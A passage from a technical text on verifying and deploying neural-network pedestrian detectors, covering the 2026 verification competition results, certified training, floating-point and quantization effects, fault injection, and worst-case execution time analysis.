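Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition, which had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 queries. Each query consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points, and a wrong one cost 150. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It had also won the year before, ahead of six other tools, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. The table shows five of the tools on the 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 queries:

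| Tool | Place | Properties proven | Counterexamples found | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool for comparison, runs a standard attack and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, which suggests how much branch and bound contributes.

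Eight tools gave 1,135 wrong results between them. That figure includes missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, and 955 of them came from Agate, an early version whose developer blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. An invalid counterexample is easy to catch by running the network. A false proof is more dangerous, because it looks the same as a true one. (The organisers have a separate rule for counterexamples that depend on rounding.)

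SobolBox, an unsound method, samples the inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports a property as proven if these stay within the limits. On two benchmarks, all 79 of its claimed proofs were right, but on another, which checks image generators, it gave two wrong results. A user could not have told from the output which benchmark had the wrong results.

Other false proofs could have gone unnoticed. On 200 queries about small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have been better, but it gave ten wrong results on other benchmarks. The organisers could penalise a false proof only if another tool found a counterexample, and the creators of the vision transformer benchmark had removed most of the queries with known counterexamples. They warn that their benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. To catch such tools,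 two other benchmarks include queries with known answers or hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's single wrong result was on one of these two benchmarks.

Developers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Its clean record is impressive, but a few thousand correct answers cannot prove that a verifier is sound. A better solution, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require each tool to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

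### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and biases. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but settled only 61.5% of the queries on vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights and biases.

| Benchmark | Weights and biases | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
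| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45 |

The difficulty of proving a property of a ReLU network depends largely on how many units can be on for some inputs in the region and off for others. In the two-input example, if x1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, both units are always on, so the network is just 2 × x1 and the verifier doesn't need to split. A small enough region around one photograph can likewise leave most of a huge network's units fixed. Some of the VGGNet16 properties allow only a single pixel to vary.

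The ReluSplitter benchmark demonstrates the effect using networks rewritten to have more undecided units but exactly the same outputs. The two leading tools still settled all 120 queries, but PyRAT settled only 78% and SuperSimple 43%.

The traffic sign networks are closer to what a car might use. They recognise up to 96% of German signs, and their weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1 to save memory and power. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, and the other nine remained undecided.

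### Training networks that are easier to prove

In certified training, the loss function includes both the ordinary error on each image and a provable upper bound on the error over a small region around it. The training program calculates this bound by bound propagation. Minimizing this loss produces weights that keep the bounds tight, so a verifier needs less splitting.

Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way for one of the competition's benchmarks and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 had no answer after 1,000 seconds. These queries alone used 35 days of computing time. The rate varied from 1.3% to 14.3% between networks, and the timeouts can make it impossible to say which network is better. For two of them, with changes of at most 2 brightness levels per pixel, the results were:

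| Network | Accuracy on undisturbed images | Correct and proven robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The standard network has more queries proven robust, but if every query that timed out were also robust, the wide network would be ahead, at 74.6% to 72.6%. A report on proven robustness should therefore always state the share of timeouts.

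Certified training also lowers accuracy. When Kaulen trained the standard network for changes of up to 8 levels, the network classified only 57.2% of undisturbed images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 35.5%. A pedestrian detector could not meet a limit of 7% missed pedestrians with such a loss of accuracy.

### What to prove about a camera image

Engineers have no definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and they cannot say exactly which images a network must handle. A network should have to give the right answer only for images that a camera could record, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. The common substitute is to take stored images and prove that small changes to each one don't alter the answer. This property is easy to write for a network of any size because it needs only an image, a limit on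 the changes and the correct label, which is why networks with millions of weights can appear in benchmarks.

Such regions are tiny compared with what happens on a road. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the camera moves, which is a more meaningful disturbance than a change in brightness, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 queries. But the movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The city car travels 1.4 metres between one image and the next, so a proof for one image does not cover the next one, let alone an image of a different pedestrian.

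The competition also has a benchmark based on the YOLO family of detectors, which includes SMIRK's network. Under small changes to the image, at least one box must still identify the same object with enough confidence. This property is closer to a real requirement, and α,β-CROWN proved it for 66 of 72 images. However, the benchmark's network is a much smaller version that takes 52-by-52-pixel images, and the property applies to its raw output. The proof does not cover the post-processing that discards overlapping boxes, which could discard the right one.

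Some researchers use a second network to define which images a proof covers. In one benchmark, a generator produces an image of a vehicle from five numbers: the distance to the vehicle and four that vary the surroundings. Another network then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator, which is a property an engineer would care about. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 queries, finding counterexamples to 12. But a proof covers only images the generator can produce, so, like input coverage measured with an autoencoder, it misses kinds of vehicle that were absent from the training images.

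## Checking that the deployed network matches the tested one

A proof or test result applies only to the version of the network that was checked. This is usually the version the training framework saved, running on a large computer with 32-bit numbers. The city car runs a program that a chain of tools has derived from that version for a small chip. The car's engineers have to show that the two versions make the same decisions, or repeat the earlier tests on the deployed version.

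### From the training framework to the chip

| Step | What happens | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Export | a converter rewrites the network in an exchange format such as ONNX | the meaning of loosely defined operations |
| Merging layers | an optimiser combines neighbouring layers into one | rounding |
| Pruning | a tool removes weights that seem unimportant | the function itself |
| Quantization | a tool replaces 32-bit numbers with, for example, 8-bit integers | almost every weight and intermediate result |
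| Compilation | a compiler chooses an algorithm for each layer and the order of its operations | rounding, sometimes from one run to the next |
| Vendor library | the chip maker's code does the arithmetic | rounding of mathematical functions, handling of extremely small numbers |

Cordeiro and colleagues describe conversion to ONNX as largely manual and unverified. Conversion errors can be large. For instance, if two tools number pixels differently, a resizing layer can shift its whole output by half a pixel.

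Merging layers can change a network's output because computers round numbers. In exact arithmetic, the output would stay the same. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 1.4 and the next multiplies the result by 1.2. The optimiser can save a step by storing the product of the two weights. If the computer rounds every number to two significant digits, an input of 3.1 gives 4.3 and then 5.2 in the original network. In the merged network, the weight is 1.7 and the result is 5.3. Real computers keep more digits, so the difference is much smaller.

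Compilers can choose among several algorithms for a convolution, and each adds up the products in a different order. Cordeiro and colleagues cite reports that this choice can vary between runs on a graphics processor, and note that ONNX Runtime, a common program for running ONNX files, has no setting to keep the choice the same.

In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that it can decrease in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic: an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994.

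The preparation code needs to be checked as carefully as the network, because it often also changes when the system moves to the target hardware. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6% difference in accuracy for a whole image recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing.

### Two worked examples

Quantization has the largest effect on individual numbers. Suppose a tool divides the range from −6 to 6 into 255 equal steps. Each step is 12/255, or about 0.047, so rounding to the nearest level can change a value by up to half a step, about 0.024.

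Say the detector reports a pedestrian if the sum of two intermediate values exceeds a third. The first two are both 1.03 and the third is 2.05, so the sum is larger by 0.01. After quantization, 1.03 becomes 1.012 and 2.05 becomes 2.047. The sum is now 2.024, which is smaller than 2.047, and the pedestrian disappears. (Rounding only the two final scores could produce a tie but never reverse their order. The reversal happens because the errors of the first two values add up.)

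Values outside the quantization range cause larger errors than rounding does. The tool usually chooses the range from a set of sample images. If the range ends at 6 and a bright reflection later produces a value of 7.5, the quantized network replaces it with 6. That error of 1.5 is more than 60 times as large as the worst rounding error. The sample images should therefore cover the whole operational design domain.

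The order of operations can change the result even without quantization. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, one too few for 2²⁴ + 1 (16,777,217), which rounds to 2²⁴. Calculated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is then 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1. In 64-bit floating point, both orders give 1. Ordinary networks rarely add numbers of such different sizes, and changing the order usually affects only the last few digits.

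### Back-to-back testing

In back-to-back testing, engineers run the original and the deployed network on the same inputs and compare the outputs one by one. A team could do it as follows:

1. Store the exact version that passed the earlier tests, with its outputs, as the reference.
2. Feed both versions identical prepared arrays, to compare only the networks. Then start both from the raw camera image, to include preparation and post-processing.
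3. Run the deployed version on the target hardware with the settings it will have in service, including the number of images per batch.
4. Repeat a sample of the inputs to see whether the outputs vary between runs.
5. Record the difference in each output and, separately, every changed decision.
6. If a difference is too large, compare the layers in order. The first one that differs by more than expected usually shows which conversion step caused it.

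The inputs should include a random sample from the operational design domain, extreme images such as very dark or overexposed ones, and many near-boundary cases, where a small change in a score reverses the decision. If quantization shifts scores by up to 0.02, only boxes scoring between 0.428 and 0.468 can cross SMIRK's threshold of 0.448. If 1% of the recorded images contain such a box, a random sample of 1,000 images will include about ten of these images. To find more, the team can run all its recordings through the reference on a development computer, pick 1,000 images with a box in that range, and run those on the target.

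The test should also include encounters that only just pass. Under the city car's three-of-five rule, these have exactly three detections, so one more miss makes them fail.

In *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026) report that quantization errors in a set of image classifiers were rare and hard to predict but significant when they occurred. They give no error rate, and their completed results cover only small pictures of clothing. Their finding is still a good reason to add the random sample, because a team that tests only near-boundary cases would miss confident decisions that change when a value exceeds the quantized range.

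The tolerance depends on the conversion step. If the team has only changed the file format, the outputs should agree to several digits, and a difference of 0.01 in a score probably means an error in the conversion, even if no decision changes. An 8-bit version would fail that test on most images, so the team can derive its tolerance from the requirements instead. SMIRK allows a position error of 50 centimetres, so if the original network is never off by more than 40 in its tests, conversion may add at most 10. A decision can change within any score tolerance if the score is right at the threshold, so changed decisions need their own limit.

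Comparing overall accuracy is not enough. In this invented example with 10,000 images, both versions are right 93% of the time:

| | Deployed version right | Deployed version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 9,100 | 200 |
| Original wrong | 200 | 500 |

The two versions give different results on 400 images. The city car may tolerate the 200 new errors if they are scattered, but if they all occur on images of the same few pedestrians at dusk, the car fails to brake for those people. An accuracy figure doesn't show how the errors are distributed, or that a robustness result for any of those 200 images no longer applies.

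By the 3/n rule, 3,000 random encounters without a changed outcome would show, with 95% confidence, that conversion changes the outcome in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. But the team could use the same number of encounters to test the city car's requirement directly on the deployed version. Back-to-back testing is therefore more useful for finding and locating conversion errors than for proving a failure rate. The team should repeat it after every change to the compiler, driver or vendor library.

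### Proofs that do not hold on the target

Verifiers are usually sound only for the network in exact arithmetic, which Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity call theoretical soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World* (ICML 2025). A verifier is practically sound only if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, however its operations are rounded and reordered. They proved that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

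Their theorem concerns addition, which every network uses, and assumes standard floating-point arithmetic on a computer that may add the numbers in any order. For any such computer, there is a list of numbers and an order of addition for which interval arithmetic gives bounds that exclude a result the computer could produce.

In one of their test cases, a neuron adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³, in 64-bit arithmetic. Adding from left to right gives 512, because the two large numbers cancel, and interval arithmetic in that order gives a lower and upper bound of exactly 512. But if the computer starts with 2⁵³, rounding removes each 1 as it is added. The result is then 0, which is outside the bounds, even though they are correct in exact arithmetic.

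If the verifier had also started with 2⁵³, it would have rounded each lower bound down and each upper bound up, and ended with a range from 0 to 1,024, which contains both results. So the verifier has to choose a suitable order for the additions. Szász and colleagues proved that adding from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest possible result, and they suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest result is NP-hard. More precise methods that track the inputs have the same weakness, because for a sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic or something close to it.

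They then used such sums as detectors. They took a network that reads handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy and added a neuron whose output depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. In the triggering environment, that neuron activates a hidden part of the network that changes the answer, and accuracy falls to 0.11%. They tested the order-dependent networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, ordinary and graphics processors, and batches of one or ten images. They also ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on 100 images:

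| Added neuron | Environments with 0.11% accuracy | Verifiers misled |
|---|---|---|
| Detects precision | 1 of 2 | 8 of 8 |
| Order1, easiest for verifiers | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Order3, the sum with 512 ones | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN missed Order2. DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono detected it, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck because these methods don't guarantee detection. β-CROWN is one of the methods behind α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition.

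In PyTorch on a graphics processor, Order1 classified 0.11% of digits correctly when given one image at a time and 98.11% when given batches of ten. A team that tested in batches but deployed with single images would approve a network that misclassifies almost every digit. Back-to-back testing with the deployment settings would reveal this.

An attacker has to design these networks, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary network violates a proof. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested three ordinary 32-bit image classifiers for violations on images that a verified certifier had declared robust by assuming exact arithmetic. Murray found false certificates, but only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size. A search among images with normal 8-bit pixels found none at the usual limits, such as 0.3 for handwritten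 digits.

Murray then added a million to the bias of every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still classed 9,549 of 10,000 images as robust at the usual limit, but for 24 of them Murray found a change within that limit that altered the answer. Rounding is therefore mainly a concern when the weights come from a supplier the team doesn't trust, or when the network has unusually large weights or biases.

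### Verifying the code itself

The most direct remedy is to translate the network into C and prove the property for that code. Software verifiers account for every rounding step, so a correct proof also applies to the compiled program, provided the target's compiler preserves the code's operations and their order.

Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 weights and biases. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and reached no conclusion on the rest. CBMC had the most right answers, 371, but also reported 121 faults that did not exist. PeSCo declared ten faulty programs safe, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. ESBMC made no errors but solved only 162 programs. The Lipschitz-bounded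 networks it solved were mostly those with layers four units wide.

Newer versions have not improved steadily. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs and got ten wrong, while the 2026 version solved 114 and got none wrong. For now, these tools can check an activation function or a single layer, but not a pedestrian detector with 7.5 million weights and biases.

### Adding an allowance for rounding

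Murray's own remedy works on larger networks because it needs much less computation. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's output can change. If the winning class leads another by a margin m, and the constant for that margin is L, no input change up to size ε can reverse the order as long as m is greater than L × ε. Murray subtracts a second term, E, an upper limit on the effect of all rounding errors:

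m − L × ε − E > 0

For example, with m = 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the exact-arithmetic check passes with 0.5 to spare. The certificate remains valid if E is 0.1, but not if E is 0.6.

Fewer images receive a certificate with this method. For handwritten digits, the share fell from 95.74% to 95.50%. For CIFAR-10 photographs, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, though measuring the rounding with a 64-bit run before deployment raised it to 32.95%. Network size does not explain the CIFAR-10 drop, because a network with the same hidden layers for handwritten characters lost only 1.16 percentage points. Each check took a few milliseconds on a laptop, and the method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found.

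The method could not certify any image with 16-bit floating-point numbers, which many embedded chips use. The tested certifier also handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and its theory does not yet cover merged operations or code written for a particular chip. Because these steps turn the tested network into the deployed one, the method cannot yet replace tests on the target hardware.

### Using integers

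Integer addition gives the same result in every order unless a total overflows. The product of two signed 8-bit values is at most 128 × 128, or 16,384, so a 16-bit total could overflow after adding two products. A 32-bit total can hold at least 131,000 of them, more than a typical layer adds up for one output.

After the addition, the network scales the total back to 8 bits, and the verifier must model the exact rule it uses. If one library rounds 2.5 to 2 and another rounds it to 3, a proof for one does not cover the other. Given that rule, a solver can analyse the quantized network itself, bit by bit or with integer programming. But an engineer has to repeat the proof for each quantized version, and most leading verifiers do not support integer arithmetic. Low precision also doesn't necessarily make proofs easy, as the traffic sign networks in the 2026 competition showed.

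A team can also keep the original proof and prove a bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs. In the last section's example, the original network had a proven maximum of 2 and a required limit of 2.5. If a second proof shows that the quantized output never differs by more than 0.3 in the same region, the quantized output is at most 2.3 and meets the requirement. A difference measured in back-to-back tests would not be enough, because the outputs could differ more on an untested input. Murray notes that existing tools for such comparisons assume exact arithmetic for both networks, so they don't account for rounding on the target.

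### Building hardware with controlled arithmetic

Kushner and colleagues want to change the hardware so that proofs in exact arithmetic apply to it directly. Their method calculates the most significant part of each number first and adds further parts only when a decision depends on them. For a ReLU, the decision is whether its total is positive, and the first part is often enough to determine that.

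In one test network, the convolution layers made 5.29 million comparisons, of which 99.6% needed only the first part and the rest needed two. Pooling layers, which select the largest of several values, needed more than one part in 18.3% of comparisons, and up to 1,151 parts when two values were exactly equal.

The software version has significant overhead, and the hardware is unfinished, so nobody knows yet how much overhead the method would add in a car. A comparison that takes 1,151 parts instead of one could also make a component miss its deadline.

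Until such hardware exists, a team can instead keep to a single chip, compiler version, library and order of operations. Szász and colleagues point out that bound propagation is practically sound if it follows the exact order, precision and rounding of a deterministic environment. This requires the chip maker to disclose how its library works, and an update can invalidate the proof.

### A rule for borderline counterexamples

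Rounding can also invalidate counterexamples. When Manino and colleagues translated 208 faulty cases from the verification competition into C, they dropped two because none of the known counterexamples still violated the property.

To judge such cases, the competition's organisers used to accept counterexamples that missed the conditions by no more than a small tolerance. This made the input region slightly larger, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the original region.

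In 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore allowed no tolerance on the input. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor and checked the output. If the property is "y never exceeds 2.5", the rule works like this:

| Output in the reference run | Result |
|---|---|
| 2.50005 | valid; tools that claimed a proof lose points |
| 2.49995 | full points, but no penalty for tools that claimed a proof |
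| 2.49 | wrong; the tool loses points |

The middle row covers outputs that fall short of a violation by at most 0.0001. The organisers call the rule a compromise. It makes the results reproducible, but the reference run also rounds its numbers, so another computer could put the same input in a different row.

A safety team must resolve such a case even if a scoring rule leaves it undecided. If the verifier finds an input with an output of 2.49995, the team should run that input on the target and add it to the near-boundary cases. If the verifier finds no such input, the team can try to prove a stricter limit, such as 2.4, to leave room for rounding.

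### When a bit flips

Even a perfectly converted network can change in service. Radiation, heat or an unstable power supply can flip a bit in memory or during a calculation. How much damage this does depends on the bit. In a 32-bit floating-point number, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent, and 23 hold the remaining digits. For the number 0.5:

| Flipped bit | Result |
|---|---|
| Last digit | 0.50000006 |
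| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The stored exponent of 0.5 is 126, which stands for 126 − 127, or −1. Flipping the top bit adds 128, so the number becomes 2¹²⁷. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites earlier simulations in which flips in the high exponent bits of weights had a disproportionately large effect. With 8-bit integers and the earlier step of 0.047, the worst flip changes a value by 128 steps, or about 6, which is a much smaller error but can still change a decision.

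A huge value doesn't always cause a failure. If it makes a unit's total negative, the ReLU replaces that total with zero. If it overflows and produces an invalid number, every comparison with that number is false. Under a rule such as "report a pedestrian if the score exceeds 0.448", the system then reports nobody and gives no error message.

Fault-injection testing measures how often such faults matter. In a typical set-up, which *RAPID-DNN* (2026) describes, the tester selects numbers at random with a chosen probability and flips one bit in each, which can be the lowest bit, a high bit, the sign bit or a random bit. The tester then runs the network and repeats the trial with new random locations. The tester runs separate trials for weights and intermediate results.

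In the city car, a faulty intermediate result usually affects one image, and the car can tolerate two misses in five. But a faulty weight stays in memory and affects every image until the program reloads it.

SMIRK's detector has 7.5 million weights and biases of 32 bits each, so there are 240 million possible single-bit flips. At 20 milliseconds per run, trying each one on a single image would take 56 days. A random sample of about 9,600 flips is enough to estimate what share of all flips change a decision, with a margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence. Testers need many more to get a precise figure for each layer or bit position.

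*TreeFI* (2026) reduces that number by taking the values of the weights into account when sampling. Its campaign on the weights of ResNet8, a small image classifier, gave similar failure rates to two other sampling methods with far fewer trials:

| Method | Injected faults | Time |
|---|---|---|
| TreeFI | 79,426 | 1 h 30 min |
| SFI | 753,050 | 14 h 34 min |
| IFI | 1,043,629 | 20 h 6 min |

Across three networks, the estimates for weight faults differed from those of the other methods by at most 0.0437% on average. But these estimates cover only what happens after a bit flips, so the team also has to know how often bits flip in its hardware to get a failure rate per hour. If a bit in the weights flips once in 10,000 hours and 2% of flips are harmful (both illustrative figures), a harmful fault occurs about once in 500,000 hours.

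Flipping one bit at a time is also a simplification. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a graphics processor, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. Other faults turned results into zero, infinity or invalid numbers, and the errors were not independent. Testers should therefore inject these error patterns as well, and repeat some trials on the actual chip, because fault rates from one type of hardware do not apply directly to another.

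Engineers can protect the weights with error-correcting memory or a checksum. If the program checks the weights once a second and reloads them after an error, a faulty weight affects about ten images. The program can also reject intermediate values far outside the range that occurred in testing, which would catch a weight corrupted to 1.7 × 10³⁸ but not one corrupted to −0.5. Engineers can repeat the fault-injection campaign with these protections on to measure how many harmful faults still get through.

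## Bounding execution time on the target hardware

The city car has 100 milliseconds for preparation, running the network and post-processing. To show that the car keeps to this limit, engineers need an upper bound on the worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest a piece of code can take to run on given hardware.

A low average execution time does not limit how long a single run can take. The YOLO detector described earlier took 26 to 30 milliseconds on average on a Jetson Orin NX. If a detector like this took 28 milliseconds in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 300 milliseconds in the other, its average would still be only 28.3 milliseconds. But more images would arrive during the slow run, so three results in a row would be late or missing, one more than the car's three-of-five rule allows.

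### Fixed loops, varying times

A feed-forward network runs the same loops for every image. *te-comp* (2026) describes a compiler that turns a network into C code for small processors, and every loop in that code has a length fixed before the program runs. The number of operations is therefore known, but the time they take can still vary, which makes the execution time harder to bound.

Execution time depends partly on the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Fetching a number from main memory can take tens or hundreds of times as long as fetching it from the cache. The 30 megabytes of weights in SMIRK's detector don't fit into the caches of most embedded processors. *CodeJeNN* (2026) notes that when a network outgrows the cache, memory access rather than arithmetic limits its speed. The contents of the cache depend on which programs ran before.

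Other programs can slow the network down by competing for the same memory, bus or processor. This delay is called interference. On a graphics processor (GPU), the manufacturer's software and hardware also control when each program's work starts, and much of that process is undocumented.

The number of operations in post-processing varies. To remove overlapping boxes, a simple program may compare every box with every other one, which takes up to 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000.

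### Operation counts as a guide to speed

Developers often compare networks by their multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), each of which is one multiplication and one addition. Lee, Choi and Park (2026), in *Hidden Costs for Inference with Deep Network on Embedded System Devices*, tested this measure on a small computer with a four-core processor. They built three networks that read handwritten digits and averaged the time over 100 images:

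| Network | Weights and biases | MACs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutions | 15,090 | 1,185,800 | 3.3 ms |
| Pairs of smaller convolutions | 12,650 | 616,616 | 4.0 ms |
| Separable convolutions | 10,336 | 125,440 | 6.0 ms |

The last network needs about a tenth as many operations as the first but takes almost twice as long. Separable convolutions split one large step into several small ones, and the MAC count excludes the work each step adds, such as selecting parts of an array and reserving memory.

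The ranking of two networks can also reverse between computers. Lee and colleagues timed the convolution layers of InceptionV4 and Xception, two larger image classifiers:

| Computer | InceptionV4 | Xception |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded processor | 782 ms | 2,510 ms |
| Desktop processor, 24 cores | 36 ms | 14 ms |
| Desktop GPU | 9 ms | 3 ms |

A team that chose the network that ran faster on a desktop computer would get the slower one in the vehicle. On the embedded processor, only about half of Xception's time went into convolutions. Lee and colleagues used PyTorch, a general-purpose framework, and code generated for the target would probably avoid much of the overhead. The ratios may therefore not apply to a finished product, but they show why a team has to time its network on the target hardware.

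### Static WCET analysis

Static analysis calculates a bound from the program and a model of the processor, without running the program. It usually works like this:

1. Compile the code for the target, and work out from the machine code which blocks of instructions can follow one another.
2. Set an upper limit on how often each loop repeats.
3. Use the processor model to calculate the most clock cycles each block can take, including every cache miss that the tool cannot rule out.
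4. Find the most expensive path. A solver chooses how often each block runs so as to maximise the total time, subject to the loop limits and the possible order of the blocks.

In one layer of an ACAS Xu network, 50 units each multiply 50 inputs by weights, so the innermost block of code runs 2,500 times. Suppose each run takes at most 8 cycles, plus 100 if the weight has to come from main memory. The processor fetches 16 weights at a time, so a tool that can track the cache needs to count only 157 fetches, which gives a bound of 2,500 × 8 + 157 × 100 = 35,700 cycles. A tool that cannot track the cache must count a fetch on every run, which gives 2,500 × 108 = 270,000 cycles. Both bounds are correct, but the second is more than seven times as high and might lead engineers to reject a network that is fast enough.

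The result is a true bound only if the processor model is accurate, the loop limits are right, the calculation includes interference, and the analysed machine code is the code that runs in the vehicle. Some processors have timing anomalies, in which a cache hit in one place makes the whole program slower, so adding up the worst case of each block may not be safe.

If a measured run exceeds the bound, at least one assumption is wrong, but finding no such run proves little because the tests may have missed the conditions that would expose the error. Often the analysis cannot start because no tool has a model of the chosen processor. Open-source tools include OTAWA and the one in *LLTA* (2026).

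### ACETONE on four cores

The program ACETONE turns a trained network into simple C code intended for certification in aircraft. It originally produced code for one processor core. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) extended it to several cores in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* and used OTAWA to bound the execution time of the generated code.

Their method treats each layer as a task with its own time bound. A scheduler assigns the tasks to cores before the code is compiled. It can also repeat a layer on several cores to avoid waiting for a transfer between them. The cores exchange data through shared memory, and flags show when the data is ready. To bound the whole network's execution time, the team added up the layers' time bounds on each core and, wherever cores had to wait for one another, continued from the slowest core's total.

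The test network is based on GoogLeNet and has two modules, each with four independent branches. The other layers form a chain in which each layer depends on the result of the previous one.

| | One core (cycles) | Four cores (cycles) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static bound, whole network | 2.90 × 10¹⁰ | 2.68 × 10¹⁰ | 8% |
| Static bound, parallel part | 4.81 × 10⁹ | 2.60 × 10⁹ | 46% |
| Measured, whole network | 2.42 × 10⁹ | 2.22 × 10⁹ | 8% |
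| Measured, parallel part | 2.72 × 10⁸ | 1.86 × 10⁸ | 31% |

Four cores reduce the overall bound so little because two convolution layers in the chain account for about 83% of it. Speeding up the parallel part can therefore reduce the bound by at most about 17%. Splitting those two layers into parallel pieces before giving the network to ACETONE would reduce the bound more.

According to Aït-Aïssa and colleagues, the measured gain in the parallel part is smaller because a core must wait to overwrite shared data until another core has read it. Their bounds for the transfers cover copying the data, but a complete bound would also have to include this wait. Outside the parallel part, the layers took almost the same time in both versions, so the published layer times account for an overall reduction of less than 4%, not the measured 8%.

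The team ran the code on a Texas Instruments chip, but OTAWA had no model of that chip, so they calculated the bounds for another ARM processor, the LPC2138. There is therefore no bound for the hardware they measured. The measured times are about a twelfth of the calculated bounds, but because the processors differ, this ratio doesn't show how pessimistic the bounds are.

They also left a detailed study of interference out of scope and added a margin to cover interference, but did not give the margin's size. The size matters because, in the measurements, loading the input took 3.4 times as long when all four cores did it at once, although most other layers barely slowed down.

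The team made only ten measurements. In one of them, a layer took twice as long as in the other nine. A delay that occurs in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten runs. The study is useful for comparing schedules, but an engineer therefore could not use its figures to show that a component meets a deadline.

### Measurement with a margin

When no tool supports the processor, most teams measure the time and add a safety margin:

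1. Fix the software version, clock settings and power mode, and run all the other programs that will run in the vehicle.
2. Create slow conditions on purpose, such as a hot computer, a cache filled with other data, and an image with as many boxes as post-processing accepts.
3. Time every stage and every complete run. Keep the slowest results, including outliers.
4. Add a margin and compare the total with the deadline.

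Suppose the slowest complete run takes 59 milliseconds, while the slowest preparation, network and post-processing times are 9, 38 and 21 milliseconds. Those three times add up to 68 milliseconds, which is more than 59 because the stages were never all at their slowest in the same run. Starting from 68 is safer, and adding a 20% margin gives 81.6 milliseconds, which is within the 100-millisecond limit.

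The 20% margin is a matter of judgement. This method assumes that the tests came close to the worst case and that the margin covers the difference. If the longest measured time is still rising after tens of thousands of runs, the tests have probably not come close enough. Any run in service that takes longer than the bound shows that the bound was too low.

Small samples are especially misleading. In *Statistical Analysis for Energy-Efficient Satellite Edge Computing with Latency Guarantees* (2026), estimates from a few timings on embedded GPUs were regularly too low, so the system chose too slow a clock speed and missed far more than the intended 5% of deadlines. The GPU scheduler in *DARIS* (2025) predicts each run time from the longest of the last five. In one configuration, the actual time often exceeded the prediction. Such errors may be acceptable for a scheduler that can adjust afterwards,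 but the prediction is not a bound on execution time.

### Estimates from extreme-value statistics

Extreme-value statistics estimates how often a run will take longer than any run in the tests. The result is a probabilistic WCET, such as "at most one run in a million takes more than 27.3 milliseconds". A common version works as follows:

1. Time thousands of runs under the conditions expected in service.
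2. Check that the times are independent of one another and do not drift.
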